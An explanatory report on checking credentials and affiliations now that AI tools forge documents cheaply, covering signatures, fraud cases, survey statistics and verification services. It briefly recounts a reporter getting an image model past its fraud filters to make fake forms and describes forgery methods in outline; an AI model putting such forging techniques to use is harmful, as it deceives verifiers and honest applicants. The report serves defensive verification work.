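# Verifying credentials and affiliations when AI can forge documents cheaply

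## What a check on a credential has to establish

A credential is an organisation's statement about a person, for example that she holds a degree, has a job, won an award or has an offer. Many credentials record an affiliation, which is a current or past tie to the organisation, such as employment or enrolment. The issuer is the organisation that supposedly made the statement. The applicant is the person who presents the credential, and the verifier is the employer, fellowship or grant programme that must decide whether to believe it. Verifiers have long accepted copies as proof, such as scanned transcripts, PDF letters, emails and screenshots. Image models and coding agents (AI programs that write and run code) can now produce such copies in minutes, so verifiers have to work out how far they can still rely on a copy.

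A research fellowship might match the salary an applicant gives up to join it. One applicant claims to work as an engineer at a robotics company and sends three files. The first is a PDF offer letter on the company's letterhead, with a salary of $82,000 and a manager's signature. The second is a forwarded email from the company's recruiter confirming the start date. The third is a screenshot of the applicant's account on the company's staff system, showing a name, photograph and job title. All three look right, but nobody at the fellowship has ever dealt with the company.

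### Four questions

Before it relies on those files, the fellowship needs answers to four questions.

- Is the issuer genuine and honest? The robotics company might have no existence beyond its website. Or it might be real and employ a manager who writes letters for friends. The equivalent in education is the diploma mill, a business that sells degrees without teaching anyone.
- Did the issuer say this? The company might never have written to the applicant, or it might have offered $62,000.
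- Is it still true? A letter records how things stood on one day. The applicant may have resigned since, or the company may have withdrawn the offer.
- Is the applicant the person meant? The letter might be authentic and belong to a friend, or to a stranger with the same name.

The fellowship cannot settle any of these by looking at the letter. A well-made letter from an invented company looks like one from a real company, and a letter looks the same after its subject leaves the job. The email and the screenshot add less evidence than they seem to, because the applicant supplied all three files, and someone who forged one could make the others match.

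A check that answers one of the questions can completely miss another, so it helps to keep them separate. A phone call to the company would immediately expose a forged letter. But if a manager there wrote a false letter and also answers the phone, the manager would simply repeat the false claim.

### Why looking official once carried weight

It was reasonable to judge a paper credential by its appearance. A university printed its degrees on heavy stock, pressed a seal into them and had an officer sign in ink. A forger needed the stock, the press, skill and hours of work for each copy. Issuers had to update these protections as copying technology improved. The Atlantic's *Deepfakes Are Coming for Your Bank Account* (2026) reports that the United States redesigned its banknotes in the 1990s, after colour copiers and home printers became common. Specialists still examine the appearance of paper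 documents. Daniel Mueller works at Educational Credential Evaluators, a non-profit that assesses foreign qualifications for American institutions and others. In *Building trust in the time of AI-generated fraud* (2026), he reports that many credentials still exist only on paper, and that the organisation compares every new document with a database of authenticated ones.

The offer letter in the example never existed on paper, so it has no stock, ink or embossing to examine. Its letterhead and the manager's signature are just images, and anyone who has received one real letter from the company has both. A screenshot offers even less, because it is an image that may not match what any screen displayed.

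The difficulty of editing such files well used to protect them. People could always alter PDFs, but most of those tempted lacked the specialist software or graphic design skills to do it convincingly, says Karin Verspoor, a dean of computing at RMIT University in Melbourne, in Information Age's *1 in 5 borrowers use AI to fake mortgage documents* (2026). The same article covers a survey of 1,018 Australian borrowers, 18 per cent of whom said they had used AI to create or alter documents for a home loan. The survey did not separate people who prepared truthful documents from people who falsified them, so the figure does not measure fraud, but it does suggest that the skill barrier has gone.

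The barrier to forgery mattered because a clean appearance is stronger evidence when fewer forgeries look clean. Suppose every genuine letter passes inspection. If half of all forged letters contain a visible slip, finding none doubles the odds that a letter is genuine. If only one forgery in twenty contains a slip, finding none raises the odds by about 5 per cent, so the inspection is hardly worth doing.

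### What current tools can produce

Forgers used to rely on manual tools such as Photoshop. *Beyond Natural Images* (Fu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes how image models can now generate a whole document or modify an existing one. Automated detectors do worse on these forgeries than on AI-made photographs. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of attacks on identity documents, also distinguishes AI-assisted edits to one part of a document from forgeries that a model generates in full.

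Forging whole documents became much easier once image models could handle text. Earlier models garbled words, which gave many fakes away. OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026 and listed "dense text" among its improvements. Within about a week, a reporter for The Atlantic had used it to make more than 100 fraudulent images, including tax forms, invoices, doctor's notes and bank alerts. The reporter found it best at screenshots. Some images had mistakes that a busy reviewer could easily miss, such as a receipt with the wrong state tax and a map with a car journey across open water. OpenAI forbids fraudulent uses, and its *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports that in a test with prompts designed to draw out forbidden images, 99.1 per cent of the images were either harmless or stopped by the filters. That test pooled every kind of forbidden image, including violence and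 sexual content, so the reporter's experience is the better guide to how the filters treat a forged invoice.

For offer letters, edits to a single field are the greater worry, because the forger starts from a real letter and changes only a name or a number. *OpenAI launches Images 2.5 with faster editing tools* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that OpenAI's next version, Images 2.5, is more reliable at changing one part of a picture without altering the rest. OpenAI released Images 2.6 in November, promising still more precise editing and putting use of its image tools at 4 billion pictures a week (*Introducing Images 2.6*, 2026). Coding agents can also rewrite the text inside a PDF while keeping the issuer's original fonts and layout.

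The third product is the website to go with the letter. Criminals used an AI site builder to copy the home page of the security company Malwarebytes, and Malwarebytes' *Criminals are using AI website builders to clone major brands* (2026) reports that such a copy takes minutes and no design or coding skill. *AI makes it easier to code websites including ones that scam consumers* (McCarty Carino, 2026) reports that the security firm Netcraft has counted 100,000 AI-generated sites impersonating almost 200 brands. Those sites targeted shoppers, but Mueller warns that the same technique can produce fake verification platforms and knockoff recognition sites in education. A fellowship that checks a letter through the web address on its letterhead may therefore be contacting the forger.

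The closest measurement of how often people catch these forgeries by eye comes from lending. In *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026) took 47 genuine financial documents, including pay stubs and tax forms, and had coding agents replace the owner's identity with those of three invented applicants, leaving every amount and date unchanged. Three people with experience in underwriting or loan processing each received one applicant's package and instructions to review it as usual, with no warning that anything was false. Of their 132 judgements, all on forged files, 115 were "Clear".

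Only 14 judgements, about one in ten, raised a concern that traced back to an actual edit. All 14 cited mismatched identifiers, such as an account number that differed between two parts of the same statement. The researchers had known about those mismatches and left them in. No reviewer raised a valid concern about the 31 files where the researchers found no mismatch. No complaint about appearance pointed to a real alteration. Reviewers objected to cropped-looking transactions and to uneven backgrounds on savings statements, but the genuine statements had the same features.

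This is a small study from Scam.ai, a company that sells forgery detection, and it included no genuine files, so it cannot show how often the reviewers would have doubted an honest applicant. Even if they would have passed every genuine file, a "Clear" from them would raise the odds that a file is genuine by only about 15 per cent. An offer letter probably gives a reviewer less to check than a bank statement does, because it has one page and few numbers that could contradict each other. Expertise may not help either. Hany Farid, for many years the best-known specialist in digital forensics, now doubts his own ability to spot fakes, according to PYMNTS's *Deepfakes Leave Digital Forensics Expert Doubting His Abilities* (2026). Vinogradov (2026), in *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?*, found that the models copied the surface of identity cards but missed the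 deeper security structure, which offer letters don't have.

### Hashes, keys and signatures

A born-digital file can have a protection that does not depend on how it looks. It rests on two pieces of mathematics.

A hash function is a fixed procedure that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, called its hash. The same file always gives the same hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 64 characters whether the file is a one-page letter or a feature film, and moving a single comma produces a string with no visible relation to the old one. Cryptographers design these functions so that nobody can in practice find two files with the same hash, which lets a hash identify a file's exact content.

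A hash alone would not stop the applicant, who could alter the letter and compute a new hash. The company has to add a digital signature that only it can make. It does this with two linked numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it publishes. The public key can be used to check signatures but not to make them. To sign the letter, the company computes the hash, combines it with the private key, and sends the resulting signature with the file. The fellowship then computes the hash of the file it received and uses the public key to test whether the signature fits that hash.

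This example uses RSA, one of the standard signature schemes, with numbers small enough for a pocket calculator. Suppose the company's real offer was $62,000, and the hash of the letter is the remainder after dividing the salary by 53, which is 43. The company's private key is 27, so it multiplies together 27 copies of 43, divides by 55 and keeps the remainder, 32, as the signature. The public key is the pair 3 and 55. The fellowship multiplies together 3 copies of the signature to get 32,768, then divides by 55 and gets a remainder of 43, the same as the hash. Now suppose the applicant changes the 6 in the salary to an 8.

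| | Letter as the company signed it | Letter after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | $62,000 | $82,000 |
| Hash that the fellowship computes from the letter | 43 | 9 |
| Signature attached to the letter | 32 | 32 |
| Hash that the fellowship recovers from the signature | 43 | 43 |
| Result | The two agree | The signature fails |

To make the altered letter pass the check, the applicant would need the signature for 9, and making it requires the private key. In this toy version, anyone could work out that key by factoring 55 into 5 and 11. A false salary of $62,053 would also pass with the original signature, because it leaves the same remainder as the true salary. Real schemes use numbers hundreds of digits long to prevent the first attack and proper hash functions to prevent the second. The manager's handwritten signature at the foot of the PDF doesn't protect the contents in this way,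 because it is part of the image and looks the same whatever salary appears above it.

According to Suzuki and Abe (2026), in *A Verifier-Centric Conceptual Model for Digital Credential Ecosystems*, a valid signature proves only that whoever controls the private key signed the content and that the content has not changed since. Even the first of these rests on an assumption, because the arithmetic shows only that a signature fits some content under some public key. The fellowship must find, and decide to trust, other information showing that the key belongs to the robotics company and not to an applicant who generated a key pair the night before.

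Suzuki and Abe accordingly divide a verifier's work into checking the signature, interpreting what the content asserts, and deciding whether to accept the credential. Everyone who checks the same inputs gets the same result, but acceptance depends on the verifier's purpose, so two verifiers can reasonably disagree about a sound credential. For example, software can look up whether an issuer has withdrawn a credential, but the fellowship has to set its own policy on whether to insist on a letter less than a month old. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes the main technical standard for digital credentials, leaves the acceptance decision out of the standard.

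A valid signature shows the fellowship that the company made the statement, provided the fellowship knows whose key it is. It can look this up in an issuer registry, a list linking signing keys to organisations whose identity someone has checked, though the registry cannot guarantee that the manager is honest. To learn whether the statement is still true, the fellowship needs revocation, in which an issuer publishes its withdrawal of an earlier credential. To tie the credential to the person presenting it, the fellowship needs holder binding, a technical link between the credential and a key or identity that only the rightful holder controls.

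### Five approaches

Signing is one of five approaches to the problem, each with its own supporters. Credential evaluators such as Mueller favour confirming the claim with the issuer, its records or its appointed agent. The W3C, the education-technology consortium 1EdTech and the European Union have focused on credentials that the issuer signs. Email providers and corporate security teams check the account a message came from, because a company's mail system can sign what it sends. AI developers, including OpenAI, back labels that the generating tool attaches, either as signed information in the file or as a hidden watermark in the image. Forensics researchers such as Fu and colleagues, along with firms that sell detection software, favour inspecting the document itself for traces of generation or editing.

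## How credentials and affiliations have been faked and how the fakes were caught

The forgers in the cases below used ordinary editing software, free email accounts and purchased web domains. Some cases ended in a guilty plea or an official finding, while others rest on an accusation or one agency's conclusion.

### A forged application to Lehigh University

In August 2023 a student from India arrived at Lehigh University in Pennsylvania on a full scholarship he had obtained with forged records. The Star's *Free online tools, fake emails* reconstructs the scheme from court records and the student's Reddit posts. He altered his school transcripts in Adobe Photoshop and his tax and income statements on iLovePDF, a free PDF-editing website. He also bought a domain that resembled a real organisation's and set up an email address on it that appeared to belong to his school's principal.

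After Lehigh admitted him, he sent a forged death certificate for his father to get more financial aid, and the university gave him the full scholarship and paid for his flight. Once in the United States, he edited his transcript again to pass as a third-year marketing student and applied to more than 100 companies. A small insurance firm in New York hired him as an intern at $1,500 a month.

The forgeries got past Lehigh twice and an employer once. The student said that any college could have called his school and possibly found him out. The college would have needed to use a phone number he had not supplied, since he controlled the principal's email address.

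Lehigh learned of the fraud because a student boasted about it in an anonymous confession on Reddit in February 2024, titled "I have built my life and career on LIES and FRAUD". A moderator noticed that the account followed only Lehigh's channel and had posted a photograph of the university, and wrote to the admissions office within hours. Investigators obtained search warrants, including one for Reddit, and the student confessed in April. In June he pleaded guilty to one count of forgery, under an agreement that he would be deported. The prosecutor said that neither he nor the senior police officers he asked had seen a case like it. Such cases may seem rare partly because the fraud is seldom detected.

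### Messages in another person's name

Retraction Watch, a news site that covers research misconduct, reported on a court complaint that an Ohio State University police detective filed in July 2022 against a former postdoc (a researcher in a temporary post after a doctorate). The detective alleges that the postdoc opened a Microsoft Outlook account in his former supervisor's name and used it twice in December 2021 to send letters of recommendation to prospective employers. Someone at one of those employers found the address odd and contacted the supervisor, who had no Outlook account.

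The detective then obtained the original email's header, which records the email's route, and served a search warrant for the account's data. According to the affidavit, the data tied the Outlook account to a Gmail address that the postdoc used every day. Someone had also used both accounts from the same internet connection, once within seven minutes of each other. These remain allegations, as Retraction Watch reported a warrant for the postdoc's arrest but no verdict.

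Recipients are less likely to question an email address on a lookalike domain. The Office of Inspector General at the National Science Foundation (NSF), a US government agency, investigates misconduct in research that the NSF funds. Its *Closeout Memorandum* describes a recent PhD graduate whose university was investigating him because his former mentor could not find the data behind more than a dozen figures in his dissertation. The graduate copied files to a flash drive, renamed them to look like the missing data and deleted them, hoping that a new forensic review would recover them. He also registered a domain name similar to a real IT forensics firm's and used it to email the investigating official a forged letter on fake letterhead.

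The university's IT specialists uncovered the deception, and the graduate confessed. The university rescinded his doctorate, and NSF found that he had committed research misconduct and debarred him for three years. He admitted identity theft and falsifying records in an agreement that deferred his prosecution.

Forging a forwarded email requires no account or domain, because the recipient sees only a copy. Retraction Watch's *Scientist who alleged COVID cover-up circulated a faked NIH email, agency says* describes a chemist facing a 15-year ban from US federal research funding for falsified research. He denied the misconduct and said the government was retaliating against him. As evidence, he offered a 2021 email, apparently from a researcher at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), threatening to revive the case against him. He supplied it as a PDF and in what looked like a forwarded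 chain, and said he no longer had the original.

Retraction Watch could not verify the email. NIH, which keeps its emails for seven years, said in April 2026 that it had searched them, found no such message and had "reason to believe" that the email was not authentic. This is the agency's own conclusion, and it does not establish who made the email. NIH could answer with some confidence because it keeps full records, whereas a small company that deletes old mail could say only that it had found nothing.

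An investigation can also find less wrongdoing than the accusation alleged. In another case, someone alleged that a scientist with an NSF grant had forged her undergraduate transcripts, grades, course titles and diplomas. According to the NSF Office of Inspector General's *Closeout Memorandum*, she had admitted in a related legal matter that the English translations of her foreign records differed from the originals. She had translated the records herself and obtained the university's seal because, she said, the university could not translate them.

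Investigators confirmed that she held a master's degree and a doctorate from American universities. They concluded that she had altered information about her foreign training but had never given the altered information to NSF, whose reviewers had ranked her proposal first on its merits. They closed the case without finding that she had forged a degree. A genuine seal on her translations would show only that the university had stamped them, not that they were accurate.

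### False reviewers at AI conferences

Researchers have also invented affiliations to gain influence over peer review, in which other scientists judge a paper before a conference accepts it. Many AI conferences run peer review on a platform called OpenReview. *Identity Theft in AI Conference Peer Review* (Shah, Bok and colleagues, 2025), an article for *Communications of the ACM*, reported 94 fake reviewer profiles. All four authors work for OpenReview or sit on its board.

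The fraud begins when a dishonest researcher creates a reviewer profile under a false identity. Conferences ask reviewers to bid for the papers they would like to read, so the researcher uses the profile to bid for their own paper. The researcher may instead adjust the profile, or some of the paper's wording, so that the false reviewer looks like a suitable match. Some people ran several profiles, and others traded favourable reviews with a partner.

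All 94 profiles had email addresses that OpenReview had verified, 92 of them at reputable universities. Verification shows only that someone can read mail sent to the address, not that this person is the researcher named in the profile. Andrew McCallum, who created OpenReview, told Retraction Watch (2025) that 94 was "a relatively small number" among thousands of legitimate reviewers. According to the same article, nobody knows how common such identity theft is in academia.

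None of these accounts attributes a forged document to AI, and none involves a forged fellowship offer. The Lehigh student had ChatGPT write his college essay but forged his records with conventional tools. The Markup (2026), a news organisation, reported that it received more than 400 applications within 12 hours of advertising a job and found signs that many were inauthentic. It suspected that applicants had used AI but did not establish this. Evidence of AI forgery is hard to get because a finished PDF may carry no trace of the tool that made it, and an organisation that spots a forgery can reject the applicant without telling anyone.

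### What surveys of employers measure

Four widely quoted sets of figures come from companies or services that sell some form of checking. The polling company YouGov ran a survey for Hedd, a British degree verification service (Prospects, *Employers report rise in AI-driven CV fraud*, 2025). Equifax (2026), the credit and data company, questioned people at a human resources (HR) conference. Greenhouse, which makes hiring software, surveyed recruiters and hiring managers in five countries. *Is That Applicant Real?* (Employment Practices Solutions, 2026) reports that survey, and *Employers believe qualified candidates failing to make interview stage over AI-generated applications* (Kitson, 2026) gives the results for the UK and Ireland. Sumsub, which checks identities for online businesses, counts the fake documents it detects.

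| Source | Sample | What the figure measures | Result | What the sponsor sells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedd and YouGov, reported by Prospects | 526 HR decision makers, online, April 2025 | Employers that had found false information about an applicant's qualifications | 45% of large, 42% of medium-sized and 20% of small companies | Degree verification |
| Equifax | 353 HR professionals at a conference in Florida, June 2026 | Respondents who have trouble with fabricated or misleading candidate information | 73% overall, 35% for education, credentials or licences | Employment and education records |
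| Greenhouse, reported by Kitson | 500 respondents in the UK and Ireland, out of 1,347 in all | Employers that believe they rejected real candidates whose applications seemed fake or AI-generated | 89% | Hiring software, including a product against applicant fraud |
| Sumsub | Fake documents that Sumsub detected in 2025 | Share made with generative AI | 2% | Identity checks |

The Hedd, Equifax and Greenhouse surveys count employers, so an employer that has met one false claim counts the same as one that has met a thousand. If one applicant in a hundred lies about a qualification, a company with 50 applicants has about a 40 per cent chance of receiving at least one lie, and a company with 500 has a more than 99 per cent chance. Large companies would therefore be more likely to report fraud than small ones even if their applicants were equally honest.

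Hedd instead attributes the gap to small companies looking less often. Among large companies, 52 per cent said they check all academic credentials, compared with 29 per cent of small ones. Both explanations are probably right. Prospects Luminate's *AI and degree fraud* (2025), which covers the same survey, adds that 63 per cent of the employers that check qualifications ask to see evidence such as a certificate. Any employer that only asks to see such evidence will accept a good forgery and report no fraud.

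Hedd's best-known figure is that 67 per cent of large companies link a rise in fraud to AI. Prospects describes this as the share of large companies that had seen an increase and attributed it to AI, while Prospects Luminate describes it as the share suggesting that AI had contributed to a surge. Either way, the figure reflects the opinions of people who usually cannot tell how an applicant produced a false claim.

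The Equifax figure has barely changed. In Equifax's *Technology Automation is a Top Challenge for Half of HR Professionals* (2025), 71 per cent of 254 respondents said they had encountered fabricated or misleading information. The rise to 73 per cent would be well within sampling error for random samples of this size, and conference attendees are not a random sample. "Misleading" can also cover an inflated job title, which requires no forged document.

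Greenhouse's result is about honest applicants whom employers think they rejected by mistake. It suggests that suspicion harms such applicants, but employers are partly guessing, because they seldom learn the truth about someone they have rejected. Greenhouse's survey a year earlier mainly measured worry. According to Fortune (2025), 74 per cent of hiring managers said they were more fearful of fraud than before. In the same survey, 65 per cent of US hiring managers said they had caught applicants using AI deceptively, though that figure included those who read interview answers from a script. Greenhouse's *How Real Talent protects candidates and companies from fraud in hiring* (2026) describes the anti-fraud product that the company launched soon afterwards.

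Applicants admit to lying much less often than the employer surveys might suggest. Accredify's *Degree Fraud Statistics 2026* (2026) compiles figures from many countries and is unusually critical of alarming numbers, although Accredify sells signed credentials. It cites a survey of 2,000 British adults by Cifas, a fraud prevention body, in which 8.9 per cent admitted lying about qualifications on a CV. People may under-report their own lies, but a rate near 9 per cent is still compatible with 45 per cent of large employers having encountered at least one applicant who lied.

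### Counts of forged documents

Canada has the most useful count of forged acceptance letters because its immigration department, IRCC, checks the letter in every study permit application. IRCC began these checks after forged letters became a scandal. One agent behind such letters was sentenced to three years in jail, according to The PIE News. Applicants with forged letters may themselves be victims, and IRCC has urged anyone deceived by a dishonest consultant to come forward.

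Since December 2023 IRCC has sent each letter to the school that supposedly wrote it. Schools checked 650,808 letters in 2024 and answered "no match" for 14,255 of them, or 2.2 per cent, according to IRCC's *Fraud*. But IRCC's *CIMM* (2025), a briefing note, reports that about a quarter of these applicants later produced a letter that the school could verify, often because the applicant or the school had made an error. The rest withdrew or were refused. That leaves about 10,700 letters, or 1.6 per cent of the total, as a rough upper limit on the forgeries that the check caught.

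An earlier figure was much higher, at 9.2 per cent. That was the share of letters that schools confirmed were fraudulent or altered, out of 41,374 that IRCC officers checked by hand from February 2018 to October 2023, according to IRCC's *CIMM* (2024). IRCC does not explain in the note how officers chose those letters, but they probably concentrated on doubtful ones. Applying that rate to all students would have overestimated the problem several times over.

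Other fraud rates in Accredify's collection vary with the group examined, so a fellowship has no good reason to apply any of them to its own applicants. Saudi Arabia's accountancy body found 171 forgeries among 10,088 professional certificates in 2023, or 1.7 per cent. The UK's General Medical Council checked 3,117 doctors who had registered through one route and found no fraudulent documents. Portland State University judged 14 per cent of its international applications likely to be fraudulent.

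Even the Canadian count covers only forged admission letters. A school will confirm a letter it issued even if it admitted the student on a forged transcript, as Lehigh did. The check also cannot expose a school that issues dishonest letters itself.

Most organisations have no comparable count, so they do not know their base rate, the share of all submitted documents that are forged. They see only the share that their checks flag, which depends on three numbers:

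share flagged = (base rate × detection rate) + (share genuine × false alarm rate)

The detection rate is the share of forged documents that the check flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of genuine documents that it flags. Suppose a grant programme flags 2 per cent of its files and raises no false alarms. Its base rate of forgery is 2 per cent if it catches every forgery, but 20 per cent if it catches one in ten, which is roughly how the loan reviewers did on AI-edited statements. The flagged share is the same in both cases, and it would be zero if the programme stopped checking. To learn its base rate, the programme would have to confirm every file in a random sample with the issuer.

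Sumsub's 2 per cent has the same weakness. The company draws on millions of checks, including more than four million fraud attempts in 2024 and 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI and Deepfake-Powered Fraud Skyrockets Amid Identity Fraud Stagnation*, but it can classify only the fakes it catches. If it caught 90 per cent of ordinary fakes and 20 per cent of AI-made ones, AI would account for about 8 per cent of all fakes but only 2 per cent of those detected. The category is also unclear, because Sumsub's announcement refers to "AI-assisted forgery", while Accredify's *Document Fraud in the GenAI Era* describes the same 2 per cent as documents that AI created entirely. Sumsub's business is identity checks, so its data provide little evidence about offer letters.

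### Has AI created new fraud or made old fraud cheaper?

Times Higher Education's *Global cooperation needed to tackle ‘disease’ of fake degrees* (2026) reports a webinar at which specialists in foreign qualifications warned that AI had led to a dramatic rise in fake degrees and academic fraud. The article gives no count of AI-made degrees to support this. It does report that Norway, which assesses about 20,000 foreign qualifications a year, lacks the resources to confirm every one with its issuer, so a rise might go unmeasured.

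Accredify's guide to document fraud argues that forgery has gone from rare to common because it has become easy. Sumsub's *AI Fake IDs and the New KYC Risk* (2026) estimates that an AI-made identity document can cost as little as $15 and take half an hour to make. Entrust, which also sells identity checks, takes a calmer view in *Identity in the Age of Deepfakes* (2025), which accepts that AI models can produce samples that fool a trained eye but points out that fraudsters had already been able to find digital document templates online for years.

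The prices of fake degrees offer some support for Entrust. Accredify's own statistics show sellers charging $475 to $550 for a degree package in 2014 and $200 to $400 for a diploma on dark web marketplaces in 2017. Accredify found no published evidence from 2024 to 2026 that AI had lowered the price of a forged document. This evidence is weaker than it looks because sellers' price lists don't include letters that people forge at home with an image model.

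The counts do not show a surge either. Sumsub's overall rate of identity fraud fell from 2.6 per cent in 2024 to 2.2 per cent in 2025, while the AI-made share of fake documents rose from zero to 2 per cent. In Canada, the share of letters with no match fell from 2.2 per cent in 2024 to 1.3 per cent in 2025, which IRCC takes as a sign that checking every letter may deter forgers. AI may still have added many forgeries in 2025 that neither organisation caught.

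The evidence so far suggests that AI has made old kinds of fraud easier more than it has created new ones. People altered transcripts, impersonated referees and registered lookalike domains without any help from AI. But forging a document now takes so little skill that different people could start committing fraud.

The counts also end in 2025, before OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.0, so they are too old to settle whether AI has increased forgery. Equifax and Greenhouse collected newer answers, but they asked about employers' experiences and beliefs. Canada's figures for 2026 will be more informative, because IRCC has asked schools the same question about every letter since December 2023. A clear rise in letters with no match would be better evidence of an AI effect than any of the employer surveys.

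## Asking the issuer directly

Canada's immigration department found false acceptance letters by sending every letter back to the school named on it. Confirming a claim with the issuer or its agent is called issuer lookup. Registrars and credential evaluators favour it because the quality of the forgery doesn't matter. If a robotics company's file shows an offer of $62,000, a letter offering $82,000 is false, however convincing it looks.

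Checking transcripts without asking the issuer takes registrars a lot of work. Renta (2026) reports a talk at their American association's annual meeting by Doretta Kidd, who works in admissions at the University of Missouri-Kansas City. Kidd's staff discovered that several applicants had submitted the same high school transcript with only the name of the student or the school changed. Nobody could have noticed this from one transcript alone. Kidd then listed suspect schools whose documents staff had to review by hand, which burdened an office that already had tight deadlines. If the school was real, it could have exposed a copy by looking up the student's name.

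The method works only if issuers answer, so Mueller urges institutions to reply promptly when evaluators write to them. Many issuers now rely on a central database to handle these requests.

### Education databases

In the United States, colleges send their enrolment and degree records to the National Student Clearinghouse. The Clearinghouse's *Order Enrollment, Degree, and Diploma Verifications* explains that an employer registers, waits for approval as a genuine organisation, and then enters the applicant's name, date of birth and school. If the details match a record, the employer receives the school's name, the degree title, the award date and the graduate's name as it appears on the degree. If no record matches, the school searches its own files.

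Nearly all American colleges take part in the National Student Clearinghouse, according to its *Supporting College Graduate Career Pursuits through Degree Verifications* (2024). The Clearinghouse says it can verify more than 90 per cent of requests, and 80 per cent immediately. Some registrars no longer offer another way to verify degrees. Kent State University's *Degree Verification* states that the registrar has not accepted requests by fax or email since March 2025.

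A fellowship should check that it may use the National Student Clearinghouse's service. The Clearinghouse's *Verification Request FAQs* limits online requests to those about people who have applied for a job with the requesting organisation, or for a product or service that depends on their student status. A fellowship that employs its fellows should qualify, but a grant programme might not. The Clearinghouse also advises every verifier to get signed consent. If it asks for a copy and doesn't receive one within two business days, it closes the request.

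Britain's equivalent is Hedd, the Higher Education Degree Datacheck. The verifier submits the claimed details with proof of the graduate's consent, and Hedd confirms whether they match. LSE's *Verifying awards using HEDD* describes a real-time check against an encrypted dataset. The University of Chester's *Hedd Third Party Verifications and Data Collection Notice* (2026) sends all outside enquirers to Hedd and lists what it confirms, including the course, class of degree and dates of attendance. Hedd's coverage is less clear. *Higher Education*, a written answer in Parliament (Younger, 2017), put it at 103 universities and said the education department had not evaluated the system. Hedd now lists 471 recognised institutions but still tells enquirers to check first that it covers the one they need. It also lists 243 bogus institutions, which helps verifiers check whether an issuer is genuine.

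In China and India, the graduate releases the record. The China Higher Education Student Information network (CHSI) uses a national database to produce a report with a verification code. CHSI's *Brief introduction to online verification report* explains that the graduate gives the report to the verifier, who enters the code on CHSI's website. A Tsinghua University guide says a report is valid for six months and the graduate can extend it. A separate verification report can cover certificates that date from before 1991 or are missing from the database, according to CHSI's *Brief introduction to verification report* (2018). LSE's *Confirming your offer of admission* requires such reports from Chinese applicants and warns that they can take about 20 business days.

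India's National Academic Depository runs on DigiLocker, a government platform for official documents. According to the Press Information Bureau's *National Academic Depository (NAD)* (2026), the institution uploads a record, the platform links it to the graduate's account, the graduate consents to share it, and the verifier checks it on the platform. The Aarch News' *National Academic Depository Strengthens India’s Digital Education Ecosystem Through DigiLocker Integration* reports that the depository had 3,420 awarding bodies and more than 1.1 billion records in July 2026. The records include school mark sheets and certificates, so the total gives little idea of how many Indian degrees a verifier could find.

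### Payroll records

The nearest equivalent for jobs is The Work Number, a database that Equifax runs in the United States. Employers or their payroll providers send it data every pay cycle, usually every one to two weeks. A person who applies for a job or a loan consents to a check by signing the application. A verifier already approved by Equifax typically needs only the person's Social Security number. The report can show the employer, job title, employment dates and pay history, according to The Work Number.

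About five million employers contribute to the database, which by its own count holds more than 863 million employee records. That is over twice the US population, so many must describe past jobs. Some employers send all enquirers to the database. Montclair State University's *Employment and Income Verifications* says this saves staff time and reduces delays for employees.

This database could settle the salary question in the running example, because it shows what the company paid. That record would be hard to forge, though the owner of a small company could put a friend on its payroll. The verifier needs a legally permitted purpose to use the database, and a fellowship should establish that it has one before paying for an account.

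Cost and missing records limit the use of Equifax's employment database. In *Employment Verification Updates and How to Think About Them Practically*, Jeter, who writes for a background-screening firm, says that Equifax raised its prices in January 2026 and that more employees are blocking access to their records, but gives no figures. According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *The Work Number*, anyone can ask the company to freeze their report. An applicant may freeze a record only for privacy, so a verifier should not hold it against them.

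The table compares the five services. The payroll prices come from The Work Number's *Pricing* and apply to organisations that check up to 250 applicants a year.

| Service | What the verifier supplies | Consent | Price and speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Student Clearinghouse (US) | Name, date of birth and school | Signed consent advised, sometimes required | $19.95 per confirmed degree or $4.95 per enrolment check, plus any school surcharge. Most results are immediate. |
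| Hedd (Britain) | Name, date of birth, course, level, year and class of degree | Proof required | From £14, plus VAT where it applies. Real time at LSE. |
| CHSI (China) | Code from the graduate's report | Graduate hands over the code | Free and immediate once the report exists |
| DigiLocker (India) | Record shared by the graduate | Graduate approves the sharing | Immediate |
| The Work Number (US) | Usually a Social Security number | Applicant signs an application | From $69.75 per report, with no charge if there is no record. Immediate. |

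### Affiliations on ORCID records

Academic grant programmes can also check ORCID, a non-profit registry that gives each researcher a permanent identifier and a public record. Researchers can add their own affiliations, so anyone can claim a post at any university. But a university that belongs to ORCID can also add the affiliation itself, with the researcher's permission, and the record then lists the university as the source.

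A grant programme can check a researcher's affiliation for free by opening the record on ORCID's site and looking at the source of the entry. An entry added by the university is the issuer's own statement, while one added by the researcher is only the applicant's claim. A university's entry can still be out of date, because someone there has to add an end date when the researcher leaves. The lack of a university entry means little, since many institutions do not add them.

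### Independent contact

When no database covers the issuer, the verifier has to write or call. Independent contact means reaching the issuer through an address or number that the applicant did not supply. Credential evaluators worked out the rules for this long before generative AI. Pollock (2003), in *Methods of Document Recognition and Authentication*, describes the practice of World Education Services, another evaluator of foreign qualifications:

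- Confirm that the institution exists through a source it does not control, such as the education ministry's website.
- Ask the institution to send the transcript directly. If it cannot, send it a copy of the applicant's document and ask whether it is authentic.
- Compare the address on the document with the one in published sources.
- Write to an office, such as the controller of examinations, unless a named official is certain to be still in post.
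- Accept an emailed reply only after finding the sender's name and address in a published source.

These checks can be slow. Pollock reported waits of days to more than three months, and long waits persist despite faster communication. Accredify reports that World Education Services still waits weeks or months for some answers and resends unanswered requests every three weeks. A well-organised system can be faster. In Singapore, which made education checks compulsory for new applicants for its main professional work pass in September 2023, appointed screening companies complete most checks in one to two weeks, for S$30 to S$60 each. But some institutions refuse to answer third parties and release information only to the graduate, according to Qualification Check's *Organisation FAQs*.

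### Checking the robotics company's letter

The fellowship first gets the applicant's written permission and asks whether the company knows about the application, since a careless call could damage the applicant's position there. It uses none of the links, addresses or phone numbers in the three files. Instead, it finds the company's legal name and registration date in a state business register, and follows a link to the company's website from a trade magazine article published two years earlier. Older sources are safer because a forger would have had to plant them well in advance. The fellowship then calls the main number on the website and asks for human resources.

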